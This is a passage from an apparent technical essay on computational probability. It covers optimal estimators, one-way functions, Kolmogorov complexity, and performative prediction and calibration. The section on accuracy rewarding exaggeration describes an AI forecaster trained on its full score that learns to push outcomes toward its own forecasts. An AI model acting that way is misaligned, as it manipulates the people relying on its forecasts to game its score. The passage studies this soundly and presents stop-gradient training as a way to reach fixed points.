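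The difficulty is that a rival may run polynomially longer than the estimator, for example for the square of its time limit. However, the best score for a given size of case starts at no more than 0.25, because a program can always give a probability of one half. Squaring the time limit can therefore lower the best score by 0.01 or more no more than 25 times. So Kosoy's allowance requires the estimator to be close to optimal for most time limits, but not all.

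Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose the only case of each size k is the question of whether the kth program ever halts. If one rival always states 1 (it halts) and another always states 0 (it doesn't), one of them is exactly right for each k. An optimal estimator can't do noticeably worse than either, so it has to be almost exactly right for all large k. Rounding its estimates would then solve the halting problem.

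For samplable problems, a fast program can produce random cases together with their verdicts, or at least with unbiased estimates of them. For example, a program can multiply two large random primes and then state a fact about the smaller one. Working back from the product to that fact may be very hard. If the sampler needs no advice, neither does the estimator, which works as follows:

1. Generate $l^4$ cases with their verdicts.
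2. Run every program of at most l bits on all of these cases, for a limited time.
3. Pick the program with the lowest total squared error, and run it on the case in question.

The sample has to be large enough that no program gets the lowest error by luck. For l = 10, there are 2,047 programs and 10,000 cases. By Hoeffding's bound, the chance that even one program's average score on the sample is off by 0.03 or more is below 1 in 10,000.

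The limit l grows with the logarithm of the size of the case, so the number of programs is polynomial and l eventually exceeds the length of any fixed rival program. The search is still very slow. At a million steps per run and a billion steps per second, it takes almost six hours for l = 10 and more than ten years for l = 20, even though few useful programs fit into 20 bits.

The timed bet on random programs is not obviously samplable, because the direct way to find a program's verdict is to run it, which can take $2^n$ steps.

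### A verdict that looks like a coin flip

An optimal estimate can be as far from the truth as a coin flip. The standard examples use a one-way function. A fast program can compute such a function, but given the output for a random input, it has only a negligible chance of finding any input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate.

Suppose g is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. Pick two n-bit strings x and r at random, and show the agent g(x) and r. The verdict is "yes" if x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where r has a 1. For x = 10110 and r = 01101, r selects the second, third and fifth bits of x, which are 0, 1 and 0, so the verdict is "yes".

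Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that no fast program can guess this verdict noticeably more than half the time. Theorists call a bit with this property a hard-core bit. To see why a good guesser would be a problem, suppose that for some x a program was right for 90% of all choices of r:

1. Pick a random r, and ask the program for the verdict.
2. Flip the first bit of r, and ask again. The two true verdicts differ exactly when the first bit of x is 1.
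3. Both answers are right at least 80% of the time, so repeat with new choices of r and take a majority vote.
4. Find the other bits of x in the same way.

This would invert g, which no fast program can do. Goldreich and Levin's full proof also rules out guessers that do only slightly better than a coin flip.

A fast program can't get a noticeably better Brier score than 0.25 either. If one scored 0.24, we could have it answer "yes" with the probability it states, and it would be right at least 51% of the time. Kosoy proves that always estimating one half, which scores 0.25, is therefore optimal. This estimate is well calibrated, since about half of the verdicts are "yes", but it is off by one half every time. The unbounded evaluator scores 0 because it tries every x until it finds the one that g maps to the given output.

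Something similar is possible with any one-way function, even if it sometimes gives several inputs the same output. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby showed how to turn any such function into a pseudorandom generator. This is a fast program that expands a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from a random one. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent sees an output of the generator or a random string of the same length, and the agent must give the probability that the generator can produce the string. Again, the agent can't do noticeably better than to answer one half.

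### A hidden set of hard cases

In that example every case is equally hard, but a problem that fast agents usually get right can also contain cases where they do little better than guess. Impagliazzo proved this in 1995 in his hard-core lemma, which is about circuits. These are fixed networks of logic gates and can have advice for their input length built in.

Suppose every circuit up to some size gives the wrong verdict on at least 1% of n-bit cases. The lemma states that some set contains at least 1% of the cases, and no circuit of a somewhat smaller size is right on more than 51% of that set. Later versions double the set to 2% of the cases. Guessing on 2% of the cases produces errors on 1%, so the set accounts for all the errors the circuits can't avoid.

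A short proof by Noam Nisan uses a game. One player picks a set containing 1% of the cases, and the other picks a small circuit that should be right on as much of the set as possible. Suppose the circuit player could always reach 51%, even against a random mixture of sets. By a standard theorem about such games, a single random mixture of circuits would then be right at least 51% of the time on every such set. The cases on which this mixture was right less than 51% of the time would make up less than 1% of the total, since otherwise the other player could pick them. On all remaining cases, a majority vote of enough circuits from the mixture would be right. For 60-bit cases, about 208,000 circuits are enough. Combined, they form one larger circuit that is wrong on less than 1% of the cases, which the starting assumption rules out. So there is a random mixture of sets against which no small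 circuit reaches 51%, and a further random choice turns this mixture into a single set.

How hard cases affect an agent's estimates depends on whether it can recognise them. Suppose 2% of cases are hard, half of those have the verdict "yes", and all other cases are "yes". An agent that recognises the hard cases gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on them and 1 on the rest, for an average Brier score of 0.005. An agent that can't recognise them has to give 0.99 every time, for an average score of 0.0099.

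Mild hardness also becomes severe when a verdict combines many others. Suppose the agent has to say whether the number of "yes" verdicts among k independent cases is odd. Yao's XOR lemma, named after Andrew Yao, states roughly that if a fast agent is wrong at least 1% of the time on one case, its chance of being right about the combination is at most

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(0.98)^k$$

plus a small error. For 100 cases, this is about 57%. For 500, it is barely above one half. Kosoy suggests reading results like this as rules for how computational probabilities combine.

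### Learning from earlier verdicts

Seeing earlier verdicts doesn't help an agent predict the hard-core bit, because it can already make as many solved examples as it likes by picking x and r, then computing g(x) and the verdict. In other problems, earlier verdicts may contain information that the agent could not have produced.

Suppose a fast program that uses coin flips prints a series of cases and verdicts. The agent wants to draw the next item with the right probabilities, given the record so far. *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) calls this universal extrapolation and states that fast programs can do it if and only if one-way functions don't exist. It leaves out most of the details. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) supplies the definitions and proofs.

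*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines extrapolation through the source's coin flips. If there are no one-way functions and the agent knows the source program, it can proceed as follows:

1. Treat the coin flips as an input and the record as the output. Going from the flips to the record is easy, since the source does it.
2. Invert this function to find flips that produce the record. Impagliazzo and Luby showed that, without one-way functions, a fast program can pick almost evenly among all the flips that fit.
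3. Run the source on these flips, and read what it prints after the end of the record.

Conversely, a one-way function g makes extrapolation impossible for some sources. A program can pick a random x and print g(x) followed by x. Predicting x from g(x) means inverting g.

If the agent doesn't know the source, it can predict using the time-limited version of the Solomonoff prior described earlier, and the usual regret bound applies. Hirahara and Nanashima show that if the source's program has d bits, the agent needs a record of only about $d/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ items to forecast within ε of the truth in all but a fraction δ of positions. Ignoring constants, the unbounded predictor needs about the same number.

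The agent should draw many continuations and bet on the most common verdict, rather than bet on the first continuation it draws. If the next verdict is "yes" with probability 2/3, betting on the most common verdict wins about 2/3 of the time, while a single draw matches the verdict only 5/9 of the time. The share of "yes" among the draws is the agent's estimate of the probability of "yes".

If one-way functions exist, some simple sources remain unpredictable to fast agents. Suppose a generator expands a 100-bit seed into a million bits. The Solomonoff predictor makes at most about 100 errors, plus the length of the generator's program, while a fast predictor gets about half a million bits wrong. Letting the agent choose which cases it sees verdicts for may not help. Hirahara and Nanashima note that if one-way functions exist, a source can pick a hidden, easily computed function whose values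 fast agents can't predict noticeably better than by guessing, even after seeing its values at inputs of their choice.

*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for infinite sequences. It compares two measures of the information in each bit. One is the length of the shortest fast program that prints the sequence so far, divided by the number of bits. The other measures how bad the odds can be while some fast gambler can still win an unlimited amount by betting on each next bit. With unlimited computation, the two measures agree for every sequence. If one-way functions exist, the polynomial-time versions differ for some sequences by almost 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. These sequences have very short, fast descriptions, but fast gamblers can hardly exploit them.

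### One-way functions and short descriptions

*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) connects one-way functions to a single natural problem, estimating time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. This quantity, $K^t(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a polynomial in the length of x. Levin's Kt has no fixed time limit and instead adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length.

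Liu and Pass prove that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard on average. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every fast randomised algorithm gets $K^t$ wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, for all large enough n. The equivalence holds for every polynomial time limit t of at least (1+ε)n steps, for any constant ε > 0.

$K^t$ is trivial to approximate on most strings. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself, because there aren't enough short programs. An agent that always answers with the string's length, $n$, is therefore almost always close. The cryptographic difficulty lies in finding the exact value, or in recognising the rare strings that are much simpler than they look.

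Liu and Pass build a one-way function from the hardness of $K^t$. They start with a function that takes a length ℓ and a long string, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program printed. If a fast program could invert this function, we could find $K^t(z)$ by trying to invert it on (1, z), (2, z) and so on, and taking the first length that works.

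The function's outputs are unevenly distributed, so an inverter that rarely fails on them might still fail on most random strings. But there is a limit to how rare any string can be among the outputs. Suppose every 1,000-bit string has a program of at most 1,010 bits. Each string then appears with its correct length at least about a millionth as often as it would in an even distribution. An inverter that fails on one output in a billion therefore gives the wrong complexity for at most about 0.1% of strings.

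The other direction starts from a pseudorandom generator. Its outputs have low complexity, since the seed and the generator's short program describe them, while random strings almost always have high complexity. A fast algorithm that computed $K^t$ for every string could therefore distinguish the two, which no fast program can do. But an algorithm that errs on only a small fraction of strings might still be wrong on every output of the generator. If the generator expands 500 bits into 1,000, its outputs make up at most a fraction $2^{-500}$ of all 1,000-bit strings.

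Liu and Pass get around this with a generator that adds only a few bits and loses little of the seed's randomness. Ignoring the length of the generator's own program, suppose it expands 990 bits into 1,000 and almost never repeats an output. Its outputs then make up about a thousandth of all 1,000-bit strings. An algorithm that is wrong on one string in 100,000 can be wrong on at most about 1% of those outputs, so it could still tell them from random strings.

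Finding a short description is also hard if one-way functions exist. Zimand (2024), in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, proves that one-way functions exist if and only if near-optimal compression is hard on average for some source that a fast program can sample. His source is equally likely to print a random string or the output of a generator, which can produce a million bits from a seed as short as 100 bits. *The program is still there* (2026) describes sources whose million-bit strings all have fast programs of about 1,000 bits, but fast algorithms have only a negligible chance of finding even a 500,000-bit one.

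### Which cases the theorems cover

These results are about different kinds of typical case:

| Source | What a fast agent can do if there are no one-way functions | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Pass | Compute $K^t$ exactly | Strings drawn evenly from all n-bit strings |
| Zimand | Compress almost optimally | Strings from any fast random source |
| Hirahara and Nanashima | Predict the next item | Records from a source that a fast random process has chosen |

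(The exact statements also differ over whether hardness applies to all large sizes or only to infinitely many.)

In the last row, the running time grows exponentially with the source's computational depth, which is roughly the number of bits by which its shortest description shrinks when the time limit is removed. A fast random process rarely produces deep strings, and the chance of a depth above k halves with each extra bit of k. But a source found through an extremely long computation can be deep, and the method may then be no better than brute force.

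The theorem on prediction also requires the source to output the verdicts itself. If an unbounded evaluator labelled random 60-bit programs for the timed bet, each label could take $2^{60}$ steps to produce with known methods. The theorem would not cover that record, even if one-way functions did not exist.

In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) use the block method described earlier to cover every fast source, not just typical ones. This requires a fast program that approximates $K^t$ well enough on every string. A second version needs only about as much data as the unbounded predictor, but it must know the length of the record in advance, and its running time is a polynomial whose degree rises as the permitted share of bad positions falls.

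They also prove, without any unproved assumption, that fast programs can predict a source if and only if they can compress it block by block. Compressing it means using the earlier part of a record to describe each new block in nearly as few bits as the source's own randomness requires. Predicting it means predicting the next bit to within any fixed error, in all but a small fixed fraction of positions.

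The predictor uses the block method with short blocks. It tries random programs until one's output begins with the unfinished block, then predicts that program's next bit. For a 20-bit block this takes about a million attempts, times a constant that may be very large. If any fast program comes close to the source's true probabilities, this predictor does too. This guarantee does not cover the output of a pseudorandom generator, where no fast program can come close. Kosoy's standard still applies there, and one half is close to the best possible estimate.

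### Do one-way functions exist?

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but we don't know whether P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist. To prove that it does, we would have to show that NP problems are hard on typical cases as well as in the worst case, and then that a fast program can generate hard cases together with their solutions. The recent algorithms for 3-SAT don't rule out one-way functions, because they take far longer than polynomial time.

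Researchers have not closed the first gap. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, study it for the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP by allowing any fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every". If every problem in the hierarchy is easy on typical cases, the best known theorem gives worst-case algorithms that take about $2^{n/\log n}$ steps. They show that improving this to polynomial time is equivalent to showing that if a fast rough estimator of description lengths exists, so does a fast finer one. The rough estimator distinguishes strings that some short program produces within t steps from strings that no short program produces even within a polynomial in t steps. The finer one does the same when the second limit is only t plus a polynomial in the length of the string. They also construct an oracle with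 which only the rough estimator is fast, so any proof would need methods that fail when all programs have access to an arbitrary oracle.

The second gap may be real too. Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which NP is hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. In that world, fast agents fail on many typical puzzles, but no fast program can reliably produce such puzzles together with their solutions. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest calling it "Learnabilica" because universal extrapolation would work there. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (2026), they describe both of Pessiland's defining conditions in terms of how closely a fast program can approximate the length of the shortest program that fits noisy data.

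Liu and Pass (2025), in *Hardness Along the Boundary*, try to obtain one-way functions from a weaker assumption, the worst-case hardness of time-bounded complexity near the boundary between "yes" and "no". They succeed without further assumptions for a version of the measure in which programs share public random bits. Monroe (2026), in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, asks whether conjectures like these might need new axioms, but does not prove that they are independent of the usual ones.

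Quantum computers can break some candidate one-way functions, including those based on factoring. They might also allow a kind of cryptography that works even if no one-way functions exist. *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) links one building block of such cryptography, the one-way puzzle, to the difficulty of measuring a quantum version of time-bounded complexity. This cryptography could also turn out to be impossible, even if typical problems are hard. *Quantum Pessiland* (Chen, Morimae and Yamakawa, 2026) constructs a quantum oracle relative to which that is the case.

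## What happens when the verdict depends on the agent's own estimate?

Most verdicts are already settled when an agent estimates them. Even Putnam's sequence, which defeats one particular predictor, is a fixed list of bits. If the predictor changed its forecast for the tenth bit, the bit would stay the same and the new forecast could be right. In the reactive bet, the program does the opposite of what the agent bets, so a different bet would produce a different verdict.

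Write V(p) for the verdict that follows when the agent announces the estimate p, where both are numbers from 0 to 1. An estimate is correct if V(p) = p, and such an estimate is called a fixed point. Whether one exists depends on how the verdict reacts:

| Reaction | V(p) | Correct estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary | 1 if p is below 1/2, otherwise 0 | none |
| Congestion | 0.8 − 0.6p | 0.5 only |
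| Bank run | p | all of them |

The contrary reaction is the reactive bet with probabilities. If p is below one half, the error is 1 − p, which is more than one half. Otherwise the error is p, which is at least one half. The squared error is therefore never below 0.25, and equals 0.25 only at p = 0.5. More computation doesn't help, because even an unbounded evaluator would do no better if it had to announce its answer. It could still describe V perfectly to someone whose opinion doesn't affect the outcome.

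The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a forecast of the fastest route that becomes wrong because so many drivers follow it. In a similar congestion example, an agent announces a forecast of the share of drivers who will take a bridge instead of a tunnel. The bridge gets 80% of drivers if the forecast is 0 and only 20% if it is 1. A forecast of 0.5 comes true. If the agent starts at 0 and then always announces the share it last observed, its next forecasts are 0.8, 0.32, 0.608 and 0.435. Each forecast is on the opposite side of 0.5 from the one before and 0.6 times as far away, so after ten rounds the forecast is within about 0.003 of 0.5.

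In the bank run, p is the share of depositors who will withdraw their money. Depositors respond to the forecast so that the share who withdraw is exactly what the bank's economist announces. If she announces 0, nobody withdraws, and if she announces 1, everybody does. Every forecast from 0 to 1 is therefore perfectly accurate, so she can't use accuracy to choose among them. An evaluator could still rank the announcements as actions, by the reward that follows each.

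### Public forecasts that come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that correct economic forecasts are impossible, because any forecast with enough authority changes the economy it describes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount the 1954 replies from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and from Herbert Simon, who studied elections. Simon considered voters who join the side ahead in the polls and voters who rally to the side behind. All three argued that a correct public forecast exists as long as V is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

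Suppose the forecast p is a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome V(p) also lies between 0 and 1, so it is at least as high as the forecast when p = 0 and at most as high when p = 1. If V is continuous, the gap between outcome and forecast can't change sign without passing through zero, so at least one forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts made up of several numbers. The proof doesn't apply to the contrary reaction because the outcome jumps from far above the forecast when p is just below one half to far below it when p is one half.

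(Votes come in whole numbers, so an election result can't really vary continuously. This does little harm if the result stays within half a vote of some continuous curve, because the fixed point of the curve is then wrong by at most half a vote.)

The proof also suggests a way to find the forecast. Suppose the agent can work out V(p) privately for any p. If V(0.5) is above 0.5, some correct forecast lies between 0.5 and 1. If V(0.5) is below 0.5, some correct forecast lies between 0 and 0.5. Each further test halves the interval, so after 20 tests it is about a millionth wide.

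But the agent has to know V, which is a demanding requirement. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that V depends on how far people believe the forecast. Suppose only half of the drivers pay attention to the bridge forecast and the others act as if it were 0. The reaction is then 0.8 − 0.3p, and the correct forecast is about 0.615. An agent that assumed all drivers were paying attention would announce 0.5, and 65% of drivers would take the bridge.

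In Palacio-Vera's own model, the requirement is less strict for some groups. He divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Both revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits, as on a congested road, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, as in a bank run, a public forecast can come true even where no correct private forecast was possible.

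Continuity can also fail in a standard economic model. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

### When repeated re-estimation converges

A correct forecast may exist but be hard to find by trial and error. If the bridge reaction were V(p) = 1 − p, the correct forecast would still be 0.5, but an agent that started at 0 and kept announcing the last observed share would alternate between 1 and 0 forever. For a straight-line reaction, announcing the last observed share converges exactly when the slope is strictly between −1 and 1. Smaller steps can help. If the agent moves only halfway from its last forecast to the observed share, it reaches 0.5 in one step when V(p) = 1 − p. On the original bridge,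 it moves from 0 to 0.4, 0.48 and 0.496, toward 0.5.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues extended this condition to predictive models with many parameters, and named the field performative prediction. Their agent publishes a model, collects the data that follow, fits a new model to those data, and repeats. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey states the theorem with three constants:

- ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit.
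- β limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss, the penalty for errors.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ. For a forecast of one number, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1. In the bridge example ε is 0.6, so the factor is 0.6, as found above. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the guarantee fails if any of the three assumptions is dropped. The same condition also guarantees convergence when the agent sees only one new case after each announcement, but the average squared distance after k rounds then shrinks only in proportion to 1/k.

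### Accuracy can reward exaggeration

A stable forecast is one that the resulting data give no reason to change. It need not be the forecast with the best score, because an agent can also improve its score by making the outcome easier to predict. Suppose an election forecast has a bandwagon effect, and a candidate wins with probability V(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p once the agent has announced the probability p. The fixed point is 2/3. Some other announcements do better on the Brier score, where lower is better:

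| Announced probability | Resulting chance of winning | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.222 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.100 |

The agent gets the best score by announcing that the candidate is certain to win, although the candidate then loses one time in ten. After many such elections, 0.9 would fit the data better, but announcing 0.9 would lower the chance of winning to 0.83 and worsen the score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a forecast "performatively optimal" if it has the best score when each forecast is scored on the data it produces, and "performatively stable" if no other forecast would have scored better on the data this one produced. Here 1 is optimal and 2/3 is stable. They compare stable points to echo chambers, since nothing the agent observes there gives it a reason to change its forecast.

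The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent does best by stating its true probability, provided the statement doesn't affect the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* covers the case where it does, and the title summarizes the result. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, the follow-up by Treutlein and Hudson, describes a way of training an AI system that does lead to fixed points. Each training step ignores how changing the forecast would change the chance of the event. In the election, this moves the forecast towards V(p) until it settles at 2/3. Training on the full score would instead move any forecast above 0.375 up to 1, and any below it down to 0.

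An agent whose estimates affect the verdict has to choose between being correct and scoring well. If its job is only to estimate, the fixed point seems the better target, because its answer will then be true when people act on it.

### Someone set on doing the opposite

Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that keeping the forecast secret doesn't always avoid the problem. An insurer that turns down a reckless driver has revealed its prediction without stating it, and the driver may take more care as a result. Even without such a hint, a person may be able to work out the prediction.

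Scriven imagines a chooser who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, knows everything the predictor knows, and has time to work out what follows from it. If the predictor's information implies that the chooser will pick option A, the chooser can draw the same conclusion and will pick B instead. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none at all.

He goes through several replies:

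- The predictor could work out a prediction and then reverse it. But the chooser can work out the reversal too, and whatever the final prediction is, the chooser does something else.
- A third person could watch both of them and predict that the chooser will do the opposite. This works only if the chooser isn't also trying to defeat the third person. With n options, the chooser can defeat at most n − 1 predictors at once.
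- The chooser could simply pick at random. A predictor would then still be right one time in n, so duplicating the prediction and violating it is better for the chooser, if it can be done.
- The predictor could state only a percentage. If the prediction is that the chooser will pick from the first half of the options r% of the time, Scriven answers, the chooser can do so (100 − r)% of the time.

The last answer has an exception, because a prediction of 50% comes true. The chooser's rule, V(p) = 1 − p, is continuous and so has a fixed point. To make every prediction wrong, the chooser would need a discontinuous rule, such as picking from the first half 80% of the time if the prediction is 50% or less, and 20% of the time otherwise.

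Scriven compared his result with Gödel's theorem. The predictor can fill any given gap in their knowledge, but the chooser then gains the same knowledge, and new predictions become impossible. We might still explain a choice fully afterwards even though nobody could have predicted it, so Scriven didn't conclude that human choices have no causes.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the chooser both have enough time to finish their calculations. How much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose the chooser can take a billion steps and spends them simulating the predictor. A predictor with several billion steps can simulate all of this, including what the chooser does by default when it runs out of time. The prediction is correct, and the chooser never learns it. If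 the chooser has more time than the predictor, the predictor fails to finish and has to guess. The assumption can't hold when they work against each other, because each would need more time than the other.

Against any given chooser, some predictor can do enough calculation, and against any given predictor, some chooser can. It doesn't follow that there is a pair in which both can do enough, and Lewis and Richardson think the ambiguity of ordinary language hides this. They also consider a chooser with no limit on calculation, who postpones the choice until the calculation is done. If such a chooser is possible, so is a predictor with no limit, and when the two meet, neither finishes. They grant that a chooser could have any finite limit, however high, but not that anyone could calculate endlessly.

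This reply seems right about choosers who have to work out the prediction for themselves. It leaves Scriven with the weaker conclusion, which Lewis and Richardson accept, that for every predictor there is some chooser it can't predict. Diagonal arguments in computability theory have the same form, since another predictor may be right about the case that defeats the first. The reply doesn't help a predictor who has to announce the prediction, since a chooser who hears it doesn't have to calculate it.

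### Hiding the draw

When an agent makes repeated forecasts, it can aim for calibration instead of being right each time. Dawid and Oakes showed in 1985 that the contrary rule and others like it prevent even calibration if the forecaster doesn't randomise. An adversary who controls the weather can then run the forecaster's program to learn each forecast in advance.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that randomising solves this problem. Each day the forecaster draws its forecast at random from several numbers. The adversary may know the program, the whole history and the probability of each number, but has to choose the weather without knowing the draw. Foster and Vohra's forecaster is calibrated in the long run whatever the adversary does.

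*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a very simple procedure of this kind, in which the forecasts are multiples of a small step, such as 0.1.

1. For each possible forecast, count the days on which the agent used it. Its surplus is the number of those days on which it rained, minus the number that the forecast implied.
2. If some forecast has a surplus of zero, announce it.
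3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts such that the lower has a positive surplus and the higher a negative one. Announce one of them at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their surpluses.

Two such neighbours always exist. A forecast of 0 implies no rainy days, so its surplus can't be negative, and a forecast of 1 implies that every day is rainy, so its surplus can't be positive. The sign therefore has to change somewhere between them.

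Suppose the agent has forecast a 0.4 chance of rain on 20 days, of which 10 were rainy instead of the expected 8, and a 0.5 chance on another 20 days, of which 7 were rainy instead of the expected 10. The surpluses are 2 and −3, so the agent announces 0.4 with probability 3/5 and 0.5 with probability 2/5. Rain would make the record worse if the agent drew 0.4 and better if it drew 0.5. Dry weather would do the reverse. With these probabilities the two effects almost cancel whatever the weather, so neither choice by the adversary does much damage on average. A slight variant of the procedure, with N steps between 0 and 1, guarantees a long-run average calibration error of at most 1/(2N) in expectation, which is 0.005 for steps of 0.01.

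Foster and Hart call "forecasting" a misnomer here and suggest "backcasting", because the procedure only repairs the past record and does not predict tomorrow's weather.

An agent can protect itself the same way in the reactive bet. If it chooses its bet by tossing a fair coin that the program can't see, it wins half the time whatever the program does. If the program can see the result of the toss, the agent loses every time again.

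### Why calibration is weaker than accuracy

Perchet (2018), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, notes that an uninformed forecaster can pass a calibration test as well as an expert who knows the true process. Some versions of the test require almost no skill. If forecasts only have to match the outcomes on average over all days, a forecaster can pass by repeating the previous day's outcome.

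Suppose it rains every second day, and compare three forecasters:

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every day | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 before rainy days, 0 before dry days | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 before rainy days, 0.1 before dry days | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but misses the pattern completely, so the one who says 0.9 and 0.1 is far more useful despite being slightly miscalibrated. No forecaster can get a Brier score below 0.25 against the contrary reaction once the forecast is public.

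Calibration still has practical value when one person makes the forecasts and another acts on them. Foster and Hart describe a traveller who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%. With calibrated forecasts, the traveller can use this rule in any city without studying the local forecaster's habits. They also describe a large online retailer whose sales forecasts were uncalibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to buy more than the forecasts indicated. When the retailer switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the team noticed the change.

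The 1954 proofs showed that a correct public forecast exists but not how to find one efficiently. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a method that doesn't require continuity. It runs a procedure for repeated forecasts on n real cases and keeps all n forecasting rules it used. The agent then picks one of these rules at random for each new case. The resulting forecasts pass a set of tests, each checking for a different pattern in the errors, such as forecasts that are too high for older people. With 100 tests and a million cases, the average error in every test is at most about 0.02, with 95% confidence.

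Perdomo also shows that this can be worth little. Suppose the chance of an event is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is correct, because the chance always differs from the forecast by 0.01. An agent that announces either 0.5 or a number very slightly above it, each half of the time, is right on average, and no test that varies continuously with the forecast will find a noticeable error. But the agent's Brier score is about 0.25, practically the worst possible here. An agent that always announces 0 makes the event happen only 1% of the time and scores 0.01.

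In that example, the well-calibrated agent keeps the event's probability at 50%, while a blunt forecast would have made the event almost certain. Perdomo concludes that calibration is not enough when forecasts affect what happens, because a good forecaster would also use that influence.

### The price of doing without randomness

Randomising works only if the draw stays hidden until the outcome is settled, but a public forecast is usually announced before then. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, remove this requirement by relaxing the test. Ordinary calibration scores days with forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01% as separate groups. Suppose it rains on 80 of 100 days in the first group and on 10 of 200 days in the second. The forecaster fails badly, although it rained on exactly 30% of the days in the two groups combined. Smooth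 calibration averages errors across nearby forecasts, so this forecaster passes.

An agent can pass the smoother test even against the contrary rule. If it announces 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days, the weather alternates between dry and rainy, so half the days are rainy and every forecast is close to 50%. Foster and Hart prove that some deterministic procedure achieves smooth calibration against every adversary, including one who sees each forecast before choosing the weather. The procedure only has to remember a fixed number of recent days.

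If the adversary always responds to a forecast c with the outcome g(c), where g is continuous, then the average outcome on days with a forecast near c is close to g(c). The agent can therefore be smoothly calibrated only if most of its forecasts are close to fixed points of g. So any procedure that guarantees smooth calibration finds approximate fixed points of every continuous g, without being told what g is.

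For the chance of rain, this takes little computation because the agent can search by repeatedly halving an interval. Perdomo uses one such procedure. It adds up the agent's past errors for each candidate forecast, giving more weight to errors on similar cases with similar forecasts, and searches for a candidate at which the total is zero. If the event has many possible outcomes, a forecast is a list of probabilities, and no single comparison rules out half of the lists. With 60 outcomes and probabilities in steps of 0.01, there are more than $10^{44}$ possible lists.

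Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, prove that a general shortcut is unlikely. They use weak calibration, which divides the error of each forecast among the nearest points of a grid and is essentially equivalent to smooth calibration. Their proof turns a fast forecaster into a fast way of finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player of a game can gain by changing only their own:

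1. Ask the forecaster for the probabilities of each pair of moves in a two-player game.
2. Let each player choose a nearly best reply to the forecast for the other player.
3. Draw a move for each player from these replies, and report the pair to the forecaster as the outcome.
4. Repeat many times, then pick one round at random and take a grid point near its forecast.

The outcomes in each round follow the players' replies to the forecast. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the forecast must usually be close to those replies. Each player is then replying almost optimally to what the other really does, which makes the replies an approximate Nash equilibrium. (A player's best reply can jump when the forecast changes slightly. To smooth out the jumps, the proof averages the best replies over small random changes to the forecast.)

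PPAD is the class of problems that a fast program can translate into finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game. If some weak calibration method achieved a small error in total time polynomial in the number of outcomes and in the precision, randomised programs could solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Hazan and Kakade wrote in 2012 that randomised programs were widely believed to be unable to do this.

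The belief that randomised programs can't solve PPAD quickly is still unproved. If P = NP, fast programs could find Nash equilibria, because a proposed equilibrium is short and easy to check. A proof of the belief would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

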